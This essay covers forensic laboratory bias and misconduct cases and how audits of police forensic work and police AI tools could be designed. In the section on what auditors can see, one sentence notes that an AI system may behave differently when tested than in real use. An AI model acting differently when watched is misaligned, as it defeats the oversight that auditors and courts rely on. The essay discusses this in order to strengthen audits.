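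The 17 analysts worked in one laboratory under one set of guidelines and still disagreed, which is good evidence that interpreting a DNA mixture involves judgement. The evidence that the plea deal biased the original analysts is weaker. Nobody randomly assigned analysts to hear about the deal, and the original conclusion is in effect a single observation. If one in 17 analysts would reach that conclusion without knowing about the deal, the original analysts may have reached it by chance. Dror and Hampikian caution against drawing firm conclusions from real casework, and stress that context matters most when the evidence is ambiguous. Context is much less likely to affect how analysts interpret a clean sample from one person. Kerry Robinson, the man in the case, left prison in 2020 after newer analysis of the DNA supported his innocence.

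Statistical analysis of DNA mixtures still involves judgement. In work that Dror and Hampikian describe, John Butler of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sent identical mixture data to many laboratories. The laboratories' estimates of how rare a matching profile would be ranged from 1 in 434,600 to 1 in more than a quadrillion.

In 2014, Jeff Kukucka and Saul Kassin tested whether a confession affects how people judge handwriting evidence. Participants, who were not forensic examiners, read a case summary and compared the defendant's writing with the culprit's. Different people had written the two samples. Participants whose summary included a confession, which the defendant had since withdrawn, were more likely to decide wrongly that the writing matched. In a second study, people judged the samples before and after reading the summary, and their judgments shifted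 in the same way. Because the researchers controlled who learned of the confession, their results are better evidence of cause than the DNA study, but weaker evidence about trained experts.

Small fingerprint studies partly fill that gap. In 2006 Itiel Dror and colleagues showed five experts pairs of prints that each had declared a match years earlier, but told them the prints came from a notorious FBI misidentification. Four of the five changed their answer. Another study that year gave six experts milder suggestions, such as a confession or an alibi, and four reversed at least one earlier decision. Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013) reviewed this research and warned that such information can also distort the perceptions and memories of ordinary witnesses. An investigator may then count a confession, a fingerprint and a witness as three pieces of evidence even though the last two partly depend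 on the first.

### What an analyst needs to know

Many examiners object that they cannot work without context, and sometimes they are right. A toxicologist may need to know that a body lay in water for a week, and a DNA analyst needs to know whether a stain came from a victim's own clothing, where her DNA would be expected. Withholding all context could lead a laboratory to run the wrong test.

But an analyst can know how a sample was stored without knowing who confessed. The DNA experiment easily separated these two kinds of information. A useful test for whether to share a fact with the analyst is whether it changes what the analyst should do with the sample or only what the analyst expects to find.

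Some facts do both, so the order in which analysts see them matters. In sequential unmasking, a procedure described in slides by the biologist Dan Krane, analysts write down their conclusions about the crime-scene sample before they look at the suspect's profile. They can still change their minds later, but the written record will show the change. An analyst who sees the suspect's DNA profile first may dismiss a peak in the data that doesn't match it and accept a fainter one that does.

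The procedure depends on someone other than the analyst deciding what to pass on. If that person is the detective on the case, he can ignore the procedure.

### The 2009 Academy report

In *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* (2009), the US National Academy of Sciences recommended that Congress create a national institute of forensic science and give it money to encourage states and cities to remove all public forensic laboratories from the administrative control of police and prosecutors. It also called for research on bias and for routine quality checks.

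Congress never created the institute, so the incentive money never existed. The Justice Department and NIST set up an advisory commission in 2013, but the department let it lapse in 2017. A separate network of committees still writes technical standards, which can improve a laboratory's methods but don't change who employs the analysts. A few places, including Washington, DC, and Houston, separated their laboratories from law enforcement on their own, but many American laboratories still belong to law enforcement agencies.

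### The Houston Forensic Science Center

Houston acted because its police laboratory had failed badly. In 2002 an outside audit found such serious problems that the police closed the DNA section. A retest soon cleared Josiah Sutton, who had been arrested as a teenager and had spent more than four years in custody for a rape he did not commit.

In 2012 Houston created a separate public corporation, now the Houston Forensic Science Center, which took over the police laboratory's work in 2014. Its board, which the mayor appoints and the city council confirms, hires the chief executive. The police use its services but cannot promote or dismiss its analysts. Its independence is limited because the city still provides most of its money and a hostile mayor could appoint a compliant board. Texas law adds a check by requiring laboratories to report serious negligence or misconduct to a state forensic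 science commission.

Case managers at the center handle communication between detectives and analysts. They take in requests, ask the police for missing details and give analysts only the information the examination requires. A detective who wants to mention a suspect's long criminal record has to tell a case manager, who does not examine the evidence.

The center is best known for its *blind tests*, in which staff slip samples with known answers into ordinary casework so that analysts don't know they are being tested. Most laboratories use open tests, in which analysts know they are being assessed and can take more care than usual. In a 2014 US government survey, only about 10% of public crime laboratories reported using blind tests.

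The Houston center began blind testing with toxicology in 2015 and later added drugs, firearms, fingerprints, DNA and digital media. Its quality staff invent a case, package the evidence as the police would and submit it through the normal route. They aimed for blind tests to make up roughly 5% of casework. The center's staff reported submitting 973 blind samples between 2015 and 2018 (Hundl and colleagues, 2020). Analysts completed 901 and recognised 51 as tests, so most results reflect how analysts work when they think the case is real.

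The fingerprint results cover about two and a half years, 144 cases and 376 prints. Examiners never matched a print to the wrong person. When the true source was in the fingerprint database, the search listed that person as a candidate only 42% of the time. In 51 blind firearms cases, examiners reached 570 conclusions, none of them wrong, but they answered "inconclusive" in about 40% of comparisons that had a definite answer.

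The strength of that record depends partly on how "inconclusive" answers are counted. "Inconclusive" can be the honest answer for a damaged bullet, but an examiner who always gave it would never make a recorded error. Finding no false fingerprint matches in 144 cases is also compatible with a true false-match rate of up to about 2% per case. Even so, these figures are far more informative than an expert's assurance in court that the method is reliable.

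The center's blind tests resemble routine work, so they may miss misconduct that occurs only in unusual cases. For example, an analyst who slants results only after a detective calls about a murder would pass every ordinary test. Some of the invented cases should therefore include a detective who pressures the analyst.

### Two failures inside police organisations

Yvonne Woods worked for 29 years at the Colorado Bureau of Investigation, a state police agency with its own laboratories. She was fast, took on complex cases and worked a lot of overtime. *Report of Investigation* (Hassenstab, 2024), the bureau's internal inquiry, describes how her misconduct came to light in September 2023, when an intern was reviewing old sexual assault cases for a research project on the value of certain swabs. In one case the intern noticed a single number where there should have been a pair.

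The laboratory's machine copies DNA in repeated cycles, records the cycle at which male DNA becomes detectable, and calculates the quantity from that. The two values always appear together, but here the quantity was missing. Supervisors searched Woods's other spreadsheets and soon found more than 30 such cases. Deleting or lowering the quantity made a sample appear to contain no male DNA, or too little to justify further work.

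JURIST's *Former Colorado DNA analyst pleads guilty in evidence-tampering scandal* (2026) reports that in more than 30 sexual assault cases, Woods told the police that no male DNA had been found, even though the samples needed further analysis. According to KUNC's *Colorado finds DNA scientist cut corners* (2024), the bureau did not find that she had invented any matches or DNA profiles. The direct harm therefore fell largely on victims, although a missing profile can also deprive an innocent suspect of the evidence that would clear him.

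The bureau had received warnings. A colleague reported missing data in 2014, and a manager told Woods to correct it. In 2018 another colleague compared Woods's spreadsheet with data taken straight from the machine, found that she had deleted values and refused to approve the work. Notes from that incident suggest that Woods had not wanted to process a sample further. Managers took her off casework, but she returned within four months. In 2021 a quality manager reviewed the incident and relied on a supervisor's word that nothing similar had happened since. Investigators later found anomalies dating from 2008 to 2023.

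Forensic Magazine's *Over 1,000 Cases Impacted by Misconduct from Former CBI Forensic Scientist* puts the bureau's final count of affected cases at 1,003, up from 652 in early 2024. Woods pleaded guilty in June 2026 to four felonies, including perjury. In September a judge sentenced her to ten years in prison, according to KOAA's *A legacy of doubt*. Her lawyer argued that the bureau explicitly required productivity. The judge accepted that institutions can fail but said heavy workloads did not excuse her.

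The bureau says this was one person's fraud and did not reflect its practices. That fairly describes who deleted the data, but it does not explain why two warnings from colleagues led to so little. To its credit, the bureau asked South Dakota's investigators to handle the criminal inquiry, according to *Former CBI Lab Analyst Missy Woods Pleads Guilty* (First Judicial District Attorney's Office, 2026).

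The cleanup has been slow. Reviewing her cases took up half of the bureau's laboratory work in 2024 and lengthened a backlog that left rape victims waiting more than 500 days for results. Yet The Denver Gazette's *Colorado's DNA scandal* found that very few retests had been ordered in the 17 months after the discovery. The Colorado Office of the State Public Defender and its sister agency have asked for $2 million to keep working on affected cases in 2026–27.

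Takehiro Tominaga, a technician in the police laboratory of Saga Prefecture in south-western Japan, pretended to test samples and replaced leftover evidence he had lost with other material. A supervisor caught him during an approval check in October 2024. The force's own inquiry found 130 improper tests, and The Japan Times reported that 16 of them had gone to prosecutors as evidence, including in sexual assault and attempted murder cases.

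Japan's National Police Agency then sent in a team of 35, with university professors and national laboratory experts. The team found 239 improper tests among the 643 he had handled and dated the first to August 2016, ten months earlier than the local police had. According to The Tokyo Reporter's *NPA*, the agency said the local police lacked the expertise for a proper audit.

The estimate of the harm also grew. In November 2025, Jiji Press' *Saga Improper DNA Analyses Had No Impact on Probes* reported the agency's interim finding that investigations had not been affected. Three months later, after re-examining 34 of the cases, the agency could not rule out harm in 19 (Jiji Press' *Improper DNA Analyses May Have Affected Saga Police Probes in 19 Cases*). By June 2026 the number was 37, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Confirms More Saga Police DNA Misconduct Cases*. No original evidence remains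 to test in 29 of these. The agency still concluded that nobody had been wrongly arrested or detained and that no trial had been affected.

The local bar association wants people outside the police to run an inquiry. The prefecture's police chief replied that the facts were fully established, according to KBC's *ＤＮＡ型鑑定不正問題 本部長「調査つくされた」* (2026). His successor, who took over in August, agreed, and KBC notes that the new chief's previous job was at the National Police Agency. The agency knew far more than the local force and was willing to contradict it, but a body that exchanges senior staff with the force is only partly external. KBC also reported that prosecutors dropped all 13 further allegations against Tominaga in November, saying a trial would be hard to sustain. An earlier indictment against him stands.

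### Two failures outside the police

Washington, DC, moved its forensic work into a separate city department in 2012, much as the Academy had recommended. The department's firearms examiners linked cartridge cases from two killings in 2015 to one gun. Experts hired by prosecutors disagreed. Prosecutors then accused the laboratory's managers of hiding that its own examiners had re-examined the cartridge cases and also found that they did not match. The national accreditation board suspended the laboratory in April 2021 and soon withdrew its accreditation. The director resigned, the city had to send work elsewhere, and years of the laboratory's firearms work were put in doubt.

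England went further by closing its state-owned Forensic Science Service in 2012, leaving the work to private companies and the police's own units. In January 2017 an anomaly in the data from one drug-driving case led to an investigation at Randox Testing Services in Manchester. Police said someone had manipulated data there since 2013, and that more than 10,000 cases across England and Wales might be affected. About three-quarters were traffic offences. By November 2017, prosecutors had dropped around 50 drug-driving cases after retests. The government's forensic science regulator had no legal power to enforce standards at the time. Parliament granted that power in 2021, and a binding code took effect in 2023.

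| Laboratory | Who ran it | How long | What exposed it | Cases affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | State police agency | 2008–2023 | An intern's research project | 1,003 |
| Saga | Prefectural police | 2016–2024 | A supervisor's approval check | 239 tests |
| Washington, DC | Separate city department | Evidence from 2015; suspended in 2021 | Experts hired by prosecutors | Two killings at first; wider total unsettled |
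| Randox, England | Private company | 2013–2017 | Anomalous data in one case | More than 10,000 potentially |

The totals cannot be compared directly, because one counts individual tests, another counts every case that might need a second look, and the English company handled work for most of the country's police forces. But the two failures outside the police show that a separate employer does not guarantee honest results. A private company may skip repeat tests to save money, and a newly independent public laboratory may hide an error to protect its independence.

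### Independence and blind tests

Independence removes detectives' power over analysts' careers and makes it easier to keep irrelevant facts out of the examination. It also protects analysts who contradict the police. Independence alone does not help detect an analyst who deletes data to save time.

Blind tests address that problem. A few mock rape kits containing a small, known amount of male DNA might have exposed Woods years earlier, if she had handled them like real ones. They would have been a better check than a supervisor's assurance, because the quality manager would already have known the right answer.

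If the police run the blind tests, however, a commander can warn a favoured analyst, choose easy samples or hide bad results from defence lawyers. Blind tests also cannot reveal that detectives never sent in a sample, or that prosecutors hid an accurate report. In the deterrence model, blind tests raise the chance that someone recognises an abuse (v) and independence raises the chance that someone acts on it (a), so a laboratory needs both. Someone outside the laboratory should receive all the test results, including failures.

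### Planted files in the Bhima Koregaon case

Digital evidence has the same weakness, and a case in India shows how an outside examination can help. After violence at Bhima Koregaon in Maharashtra in January 2018, the authorities arrested 16 activists, lawyers and academics on terrorism charges. Important evidence came from letters on the laptop of one of the accused, Rona Wilson. One letter seemed to discuss assassinating the prime minister, Narendra Modi.

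Wilson's lawyers obtained a copy of the hard drive and gave it to Arsenal Consulting, an American digital forensics company. In February 2021 Arsenal reported that an attacker had controlled the laptop for 22 months with NetWire, a commercially available remote-access program. The program appeared to have arrived through an email from a co-defendant's account.

Arsenal reconstructed the attacker's activity from traces on the drive. The attacker had created a hidden folder and put ten incriminating letters in it. Arsenal found no sign that the letters had ever been opened in normal use of the laptop. Some had been saved with a newer version of Microsoft Word than the one Wilson had. Later reports described similar intrusions on the computers of other defendants, including Stan Swamy, an elderly Jesuit priest who died in custody in 2021. The attacker had tried to erase the traces on Swamy's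 computer the day before the police seized it.

The National Investigation Agency, which had taken over the prosecution, replied that an official laboratory had found no malware on the devices. It also argued that Arsenal's report was not part of the case file and that any dispute over it belonged at trial. A court does have to test a report commissioned by the defence, but in its reply the agency did not explain the hidden folder or the traces, which either side could have checked by examining the same copy of the drive.

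Arsenal did not identify the attacker. In 2022 researchers at the security company SentinelOne told *Wired* that a recovery email address and phone number added to several of the defendants' hacked accounts belonged to a police official in Pune who was closely involved in the case. This is evidence of a link between the hacking and the police, though no court has ruled on it. The Bombay High Court released Wilson on bail in January 2025, after more than six years in custody without trial.

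Wilson needed a complete copy of the drive, including deleted and hidden data, and an expert who did not work for the investigators. A hash taken when the police seized the drive would not have helped him, because the forged letters were already on it. A printout of the letters would have shown only their text.

### Testing a suspected synthetic recording

A defendant who says a recording is fake can turn to a police digital unit, an independent public laboratory such as Houston's, a university specialist or a private company. The police unit may answer to the force that produced the recording, and the private company may cost more than the defendant can pay. Any of these examiners needs the original file and, ideally, the phone or camera. They can then compare noise in the image with the pattern from the camera's sensor, check how many times software has compressed the file, and look for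 inconsistent shadows, echoes or lip movements. A copy sent through a messaging app may have lost most of this evidence.

Automatic detectors are quicker but unreliable on material unlike their training data. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), Chandra and colleagues tested detectors on fakes that circulated online in 2024. On a standard measure of performance, open-source detectors scored 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than they had on older benchmarks. Commercial products did better but still fell short of trained human analysts. Generators and some detectors have improved a great deal since then, so a score from 2024 is a poor guide to a detector's reliability on a recording made in 2026. A laboratory should test its detector on recent fakes and on genuine recordings of similar quality before relying on it.

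Even a good detector can mislead a court. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 disputed recordings are fake and that a detector classifies 90% of both fake and genuine recordings correctly. It flags 9 fakes and 99 genuine recordings, so only 8% of the flagged recordings are fake. If half of the 1,000 were fake, 90% of the flagged recordings would be fake. A court can therefore infer little from a flag without some idea of how common fakes are among such recordings, and nobody has a good estimate for police evidence.

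A recording that passes the detector may still be fake, because a dishonest operator with access to the same detector can adjust a fake until it passes. The examiner should therefore combine the software's result with the file's history and other evidence, such as phone records that place the speaker elsewhere.

### DNA and face-matching software

Laboratories increasingly use software to interpret the kind of DNA mixture that the 17 analysts disagreed about. The programs estimate how much more likely the data would be if the suspect had contributed than if he had not. They apply the same rules each time, which removes some of the disagreement. But the result still depends on the model and on the user's choices, such as how many contributors to assume.

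Two reputable DNA analysis programs can reach different conclusions about the same sample. In the prosecution of Oral Hillary for the murder of a boy in New York State, TrueAllele found no meaningful support for a match, while STRmix linked Hillary to the sample. The judge excluded the STRmix result, and Hillary was acquitted in 2016.

*Concerning the Responsible Use of AI in the US Criminal Justice System* (Moore, Gill and colleagues, 2025) argues that judges and legislatures should require independent testing of forensic software, as regulators do for medical devices or power plants. It says that many DNA and face-matching products have never been independently tested, and that independent studies eventually found important flaws in systems already used in thousands of cases. The paper is an opinion piece, but a 2021 draft review by NIST reached a compatible conclusion, finding too little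 public data for outsiders to assess how reliably laboratories interpret DNA mixtures.

The company that sells forensic software is the wrong one to test it because it chooses the samples and loses money if the product fails. The police force or laboratory that uses the software knows more about local conditions but has an interest in defending past results. An outside tester should have its own samples with known answers, including poor-quality samples, and should publish the software's failures. These tests can measure error rates even if the company refuses to reveal its source code, although access to the code may still matter at trial.

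Face matching shows why testing the software alone is insufficient. NIST has for years tested face-recognition algorithms on its own collections of photographs, so the sellers cannot choose the test. Georgetown University's *Garbage In, Garbage Out* (2019) uncovered a 2017 case in which New York detectives searched with a blurred image of a man suspected of stealing beer and got no useful match. They noticed that he looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so they searched with a photograph of Harrelson instead and arrested a man from the resulting list. The algorithm may have worked exactly as it had in the laboratory, but testing an algorithm does not check which photographs the police submit to it.

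A blind test of the whole process could catch this. An outside laboratory could submit an invented case with a poor image of a known volunteer, then check what the detectives searched with, which candidate they chose and how they described the match in their report. It could test software that transcribes or summarises interviews in the same way, using a staged recording whose contents it knows. The test would work only if the police could not tell the invented case from a real one and could not refuse it.

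## Audits that the operator cannot refuse, steer or predict

An outside laboratory can slip an invented case into a police force's work, and an auditor can read its real case files, only if the force has to allow it. An *audit right* is a legal power to inspect an operator's systems, records and staff without its consent. Its strength depends on who starts the audit, how much notice the operator gets, what the auditor can see, who picks the files, who pays, who publishes the findings and who can order the operator to stop using a system. A dishonest operator may be able to make the audit ineffective by controlling only one of these.

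The best evidence on audits comes from factories, village roads, local government and detention rather than from police AI. In those settings, the people being inspected also had reason to cheat.

### Who starts the audit

Bristol City Council and Avon and Somerset Police put data on more than 90% of the city's population into a database and used it to build models that gave adults and children risk scores. The data included mental health records, teenage pregnancies and free school meals. The police said they had an ethics group to review their AI systems. But a records request in 2023 showed that the ethics group had never met, according to *Police use of AI*, Cardoso's (2026) report for the civil liberties group Liberty. The explanation was that "no model has been produced for which potential ethical issues have been identified", although finding such issues was the ethics group's job.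 Two of the models ran for years before the authorities shut them down because the scores were inaccurate.

A complaint can start an audit without the operator's help, but only if someone knows there is something to complain about. A victim may never find out that an officer used a chatbot to slant their statement.

Research on torture also suggests that complaints do little to deter abuse. *Does Torture Prevention Work?* (2016), a study led by Richard Carver and Lisa Handley, covered 16 countries over about 30 years. It scored each country's law and practice on detention, prosecution, complaints and outside monitoring, and compared the scores with a measure of how frequent, widespread and severe torture was. Carver reports in *Detention safeguards* that complaints bodies had no detectable preventive effect. Prosecution and monitoring helped, but safeguards in the first hours and days after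 arrest helped most, provided the police followed them. For Britain, he credits the free lawyers and recorded interviews that came with the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984.

These are correlations across a small number of countries, and a government that has decided to stop torture may adopt safeguards as part of the same change. The researchers allowed for democracy, economic development and conflict, which partly addresses this problem. Petersen, in *Factor interaction in prevention of torture*, points out that the researchers did not analyse how the measures affect one another. If monitors use complaints to decide where to look, for example, complaints bodies matter more than their own result suggests. APT, the anti-torture organisation that commissioned the research, notes that many improvements in detention safeguards began with monitors' reports.

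The ranking is most relevant to coercion, because a lawyer in the interview room can object during questioning, while an auditor may arrive months later. It applies less well to fabrication, because a visitor can see a detainee's bruises but can't tell from watching officers type that they are slanting statements.

A lottery removes the operator's control over whether an audit happens. Brazil's federal comptroller began auditing municipalities this way in 2003 (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017, *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*). Officials draw municipalities in public, alongside the national lottery, and then audit how each has spent federal money. A mayor cannot refuse the audit, and a minister cannot use the lottery to target a political rival. By February 2015 the office had carried out 2,241 audits. England and Wales have only 43 local police forces, so it would make more sense to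 draw units or cases within every force each year than to draw whole forces.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that pollute heavily must submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. Under the original system, each factory hired and paid its own auditor. Factories could shop around for a lenient one, even though an auditor could lose its licence for a false report and could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row. They paid about 24,000 rupees on average, when an honest audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

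Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with 473 factories over two years. They randomly chose about half of the factories and assigned each an auditor at random. A central fund paid these auditors a flat fee that covered the cost of the work. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

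Under the old system, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed pollution below the legal limit. The new arrangement cut such false readings by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly when the factory was not their customer. Factories responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest ones made the largest cuts.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so they could not tell how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other, since a factory can still bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody repeats the measurements. J-PAL, the research network that ran the experiment, reports in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* that Gujarat's regulator made random assignment part of its rules in 2015.

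The lesson about payment also applies to a police force that hires a consultancy to approve its AI, or relies on the supplier's own tests. The law reform charity JUSTICE gives an example in *New standards body needed to stop ‘AI wild west’ in policing* (2025). The seller of a gunshot detector claimed 97% accuracy, but an independent review put it at 14%. The two figures may measure different things, because an alert that police cannot confirm is not always false. Even so, a seller can choose the measure that makes its product look best.

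Repeating the measurements is harder with police files. An engineer can sample the same chimney again ten days later, but a second auditor can recheck an AI-written statement only if the force still has the recording, the drafts and the prompts.

### Certain audits at uncertain times

An audit can deter even when it is announced in advance, as an experiment in Indonesia shows. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 villages that were about to build a road with public money, and tested the effect of raising the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100%. Villages assigned a 100% chance were told before construction began. After the roads were built, separate teams of engineers dug holes in each one to measure the sand, rock and gravel, surveyed local prices and wages, and compared the true cost with the village's accounts.

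J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia* reports that the engineers could not account for 27.7% of spending without the extra audits and 19.2% with them. The final audits took place only after the engineers had finished measuring, so the improvement came mainly from the expectation of an audit, which one early audit in each district had made credible. The audit agency itself had a reputation for corruption, so even an imperfect outside auditor can have some effect.

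Yet nearly a fifth of the money was still missing in villages that knew auditors were coming. Olken suggests this was partly because the auditors mostly found procedural faults and seldom found proof of theft. Officials in audited villages also gave more project jobs to their relatives, perhaps as a substitute for stealing. A police force under close audit might likewise move its worst conduct to private chatbots.

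Advance notice of an audit is more dangerous with police AI than with road building, because an officer can delete a draft in seconds, while a village that used too little gravel cannot easily add more before the inspector arrives. The police force should therefore know that an audit will happen, but not when it will happen or which files it will cover. The auditor should also be able to freeze all deletions from the moment the audit begins.

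Olken also tried to get villagers to monitor the projects, by inviting hundreds of them to public meetings about the accounts and handing out anonymous comment forms. On average, this had little effect on how much money went missing. *Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020) reanalysed the experiment and found a large effect in villages without an audit but none in audited villages. People may check less when they think an official is doing it for them. Defence lawyers could make the same mistake by checking a police file less carefully when the force is audited.

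### What the auditor can see

An auditor with access only to the AI model can test how often it invents facts, but cannot tell what officers ask it to do. For that the auditor needs logs, which some systems may not keep. Staff interviewed out of their supervisors' hearing may reveal that officers use a private chatbot instead. The auditor also needs to enter the premises and choose which screens to inspect, because otherwise the operator can leave a system out. An AI system may behave differently when it is being tested, so the auditor needs records of real use as well as access for testing.

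Detention monitors already face the problem of people being held in unlisted places. Carver describes police in Kyrgyzstan who avoided both the safeguards and the monitors by not taking people into official custody straight after arrest. An officer who uses AI on his own phone to summarise an interview is similarly working outside the official system.

Police forces also use AI programs in sequence. *Mapping the Probabilistic AI Ecosystem in Criminal Justice in England and Wales* (Taka, Sevegnani and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one program transcribes an interview and another summarises the transcript. If the transcript drops the word "not", an accurate summary will still be false. An auditor who receives only the summary cannot tell whether the error came from the first program, the second or the officer.

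Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that a reviewer can properly check an AI-written analysis only by repeating the work the software was meant to save. If comparing one file with its recordings takes two hours, checking 100 files would take one auditor five weeks. That is manageable for a yearly audit, but the time required is why auditors usually work from samples.

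### Who picks the files

Suppose that officers have slanted 10 of a force's 1,000 case files and an auditor draws 100 files at random. The auditor misses the abuse only if all ten slanted files are among the 900 left undrawn. The chance of that is

(900/1000) × (899/999) × … × (891/991) ≈ 0.35.

The auditor therefore has about a 65% chance of drawing at least one slanted file, rising to about 97% if the auditor draws 300 files. If the force picks the files, the chance can be zero, because the force could hand over up to 990 files without including a slanted one.

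Selecting a slanted file for audit is useless if the auditor mistakes it for an honest one. An auditor who had not seen the prompts could easily make that mistake with a statement like the one in *Gibson*. The table uses guessed detection rates of nine slanted files in ten for an auditor who can read the prompt log and one in five for an auditor who cannot.

| Who picks the files | Files read | Chance of drawing a slanted file | Chance of recognising one, with the prompt log | Chance of recognising one, without it |
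|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor, at random | 100 | 65% | 61% | 18% |
| Auditor, at random | 300 | 97% | 96% | 46% |
| Force | Up to 990 | Can be 0% | Can be 0% | Can be 0% |

On these assumptions, an auditor who reads 100 files with the prompts does better than one who reads 300 without them.

The auditor has a 65% chance of catching the force, but only a 10% chance of drawing the file of an officer who slants just one. In the earlier deterrence example, abuse was no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection passed 20%. To pass 20% for that officer, the auditor would have to read more than 200 of the 1,000 files, even if every other step worked perfectly.

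Auditors are more likely to find slanted files if they concentrate on risky ones. Suppose ten of 1,000 files are slanted, and all ten are among the 200 for which officers used a chatbot to write a statement. A random draw of 100 from those 200 has a 99.9% chance of including at least one slanted file. The auditor should still draw some files from the other 800, or officers will learn which files are never checked.

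A fair draw also needs a complete list of files, because a force that compiles the list itself can leave out the ten slanted files before the draw. The auditor could instead take case numbers from court and custody records, and check the force's prompt log against a hash that an outsider already holds.

The Brazilian programme also limits its auditors' choices. The central office randomly selects which government projects they will inspect in each municipality. If they find clear evidence of corruption outside those projects, they have to ask the office for a new inspection order. This makes it harder to bribe or pressure an auditor into looking at the wrong project. An office auditing police files would need to answer such requests within hours, because one slanted statement may lead auditors to others by the same officer.

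### Who publishes the findings and who can act on them

Brazil's comptroller publishes each audit report online and sends it to prosecutors, the federal police and the local legislature. Avis and colleagues compared municipalities under audit for the first time with others that auditors had visited in an earlier round. A lottery chose both groups, so the earlier audit probably caused any consistent difference between them. Corruption was about 8% lower in the municipalities with a past audit, and legal action against officials was 20% more likely.

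The 8% leaves out any deterrent effect of possible future audits, because both groups faced the same chance of one. That chance was about 1.3% in any one lottery, but over a mayor's four-year term it ranged from 8.6% to 26.4%, depending on the state. Avis and colleagues also describe an experiment in which 120 municipalities learned that 30 of them would be audited a year later. This raised their chance of an audit by about 20 percentage points, and the share of local purchasing that involved waste or corruption fell by about a fifth.

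News of an audit also reduced corruption nearby. Where there were local media, a municipality's corruption fell by 7.5% for each additional audit of a neighbouring municipality. A confidential report to a chief constable would not have this effect, because officers elsewhere would never hear of it. To protect informants and victims, a public report can leave out their names, or the details of a live case can be published later.

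Avis and colleagues modelled how Brazilian mayors respond to audits, and attribute 72% of the reduction in corruption to the fear of legal consequences. This is the main reason for caution in applying the result to police. A mayor who steals can lose office and go to prison, while American police and prosecutors rarely face punishment for misconduct. Auditing them will achieve little if nobody acts on the abuses that the audits expose.

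The auditor should be able to send findings directly to a court, to the defence and to an investigator outside the force. It also needs the power to suspend a system, since a police chief who depends on the software has a strong reason to keep it running while officials discuss a report. Sudden suspension could disrupt urgent investigations, which is a good argument for allowing a quick appeal to a judge and for suspending one function at a time. For example, a force could lose its chatbot for witness statements but keep its translation software.

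### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains many of these powers. It classes several police uses of AI as high-risk, including lie detectors, most face recognition and tools that assess the reliability of evidence. National authorities with the same independence as data protection regulators will supervise these uses. The authorities can demand a supplier's documentation and test data, inspect source code as a last resort and order a system off the market. General EU rules on product inspection, which the Act extends to organisations that use AI, also allow unannounced visits.

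The Act is weaker against an operator that abuses a working system. A chatbot that turns an interview into a statement does not clearly fit any use on the high-risk list. Operators must keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, but a criminal case can take years, so the defence may ask for a prompt after the police have lawfully deleted it.

Police forces will register their high-risk systems in a part of the EU database that is closed to the public, so a defence lawyer cannot look up what a force uses. This secrecy is partly justified, because criminals could learn from a detailed entry what the police can detect. But they would rarely learn much from a system's name, supplier and general purpose.

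The Act also exempts systems used only for national security, and a government may be tempted to apply that label too broadly. Carver found that torture often persists because of exceptions to the safeguards against it, most often for national security or counter-terrorism. The problem is greatest with secret services, whose overseers depend on the same governments.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as policing and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

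### Police.AI and its critics

England and Wales have no equivalent law but do have a new national body, Police.AI. It opened on 10 June 2026 with £75 million over three years to develop, test and roll out AI tools in all forces, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *Launch of PoliceAI* (2026). Government Transformation's *Launch of “PoliceAI” centre announced* mentions pilots in up to ten forces, using tools that sort, summarise and help disclose digital evidence.

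Police.AI can find faults in a tool before every force has bought it, and it has expertise small forces lack. But it would be a poor auditor of tools it promotes, because evidence of abuse would count against its own programme. It is also due to join the planned National Policing Service, so it will be part of the police.

Police.AI has no regulatory power to enforce its guidance, so it cannot penalise a force that ignores the pause its head, Alex Murray, called for in August. The College of Policing, which sets professional standards, has also published AI guidance, which it says does "not introduce new obligations".

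Other bodies have stronger powers. The data protection regulator can inspect police premises and records and order a force to stop using personal data unlawfully. The inspectorate of constabulary can enter police premises and demand documents, though it mostly relies on recommendations. Neither is required to pick AI-written case files at random and compare them with the recordings.

An auditor also has to know which tools exist. Taka and colleagues searched public sources and interviewed 16 people, nine of them police officers, and found 58 AI tools in use, on trial or in development across criminal justice in England and Wales. Commercial companies had developed 57% of them. The researchers warn that the list is incomplete because several people refused or ignored interview requests. By mid-2026 the same project's map showed more than 70 tools, according to Cardoso, though some of the increase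 may reflect better searching.

Police forces have published very little about the algorithmic tools they use. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) notes that as of 2025 only two police entries had appeared under the UK's standard for disclosing such tools, which forces do not have to follow. Police.AI is preparing a public register, with a first version due in autumn 2026, according to the National Police Chiefs' Council's launch statement, *New AI centre to free up frontline time, speed up justice*. *Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing* (Police Professional, 2026) questions whether the register will go far enough or come soon enough. A register that relies on forces to declare their own tools would miss the ones a dishonest force wants to hide, unless an auditor can check it against purchase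 records and network traffic.

JUSTICE wants an independent central body that sets mandatory technical and governance standards in statutory codes, as the Forensic Science Regulator does for laboratories. Murray supported a central body in December 2025, when he led on AI for the police chiefs. Liberty would give Police.AI regulatory power and make forces prove that a tool is effective, safe and compatible with human rights before they receive money for it. Liberty's plan would probably be quicker because Police.AI already exists, but JUSTICE's protects better against a dishonest operator because its regulator would not also be developing the tools.

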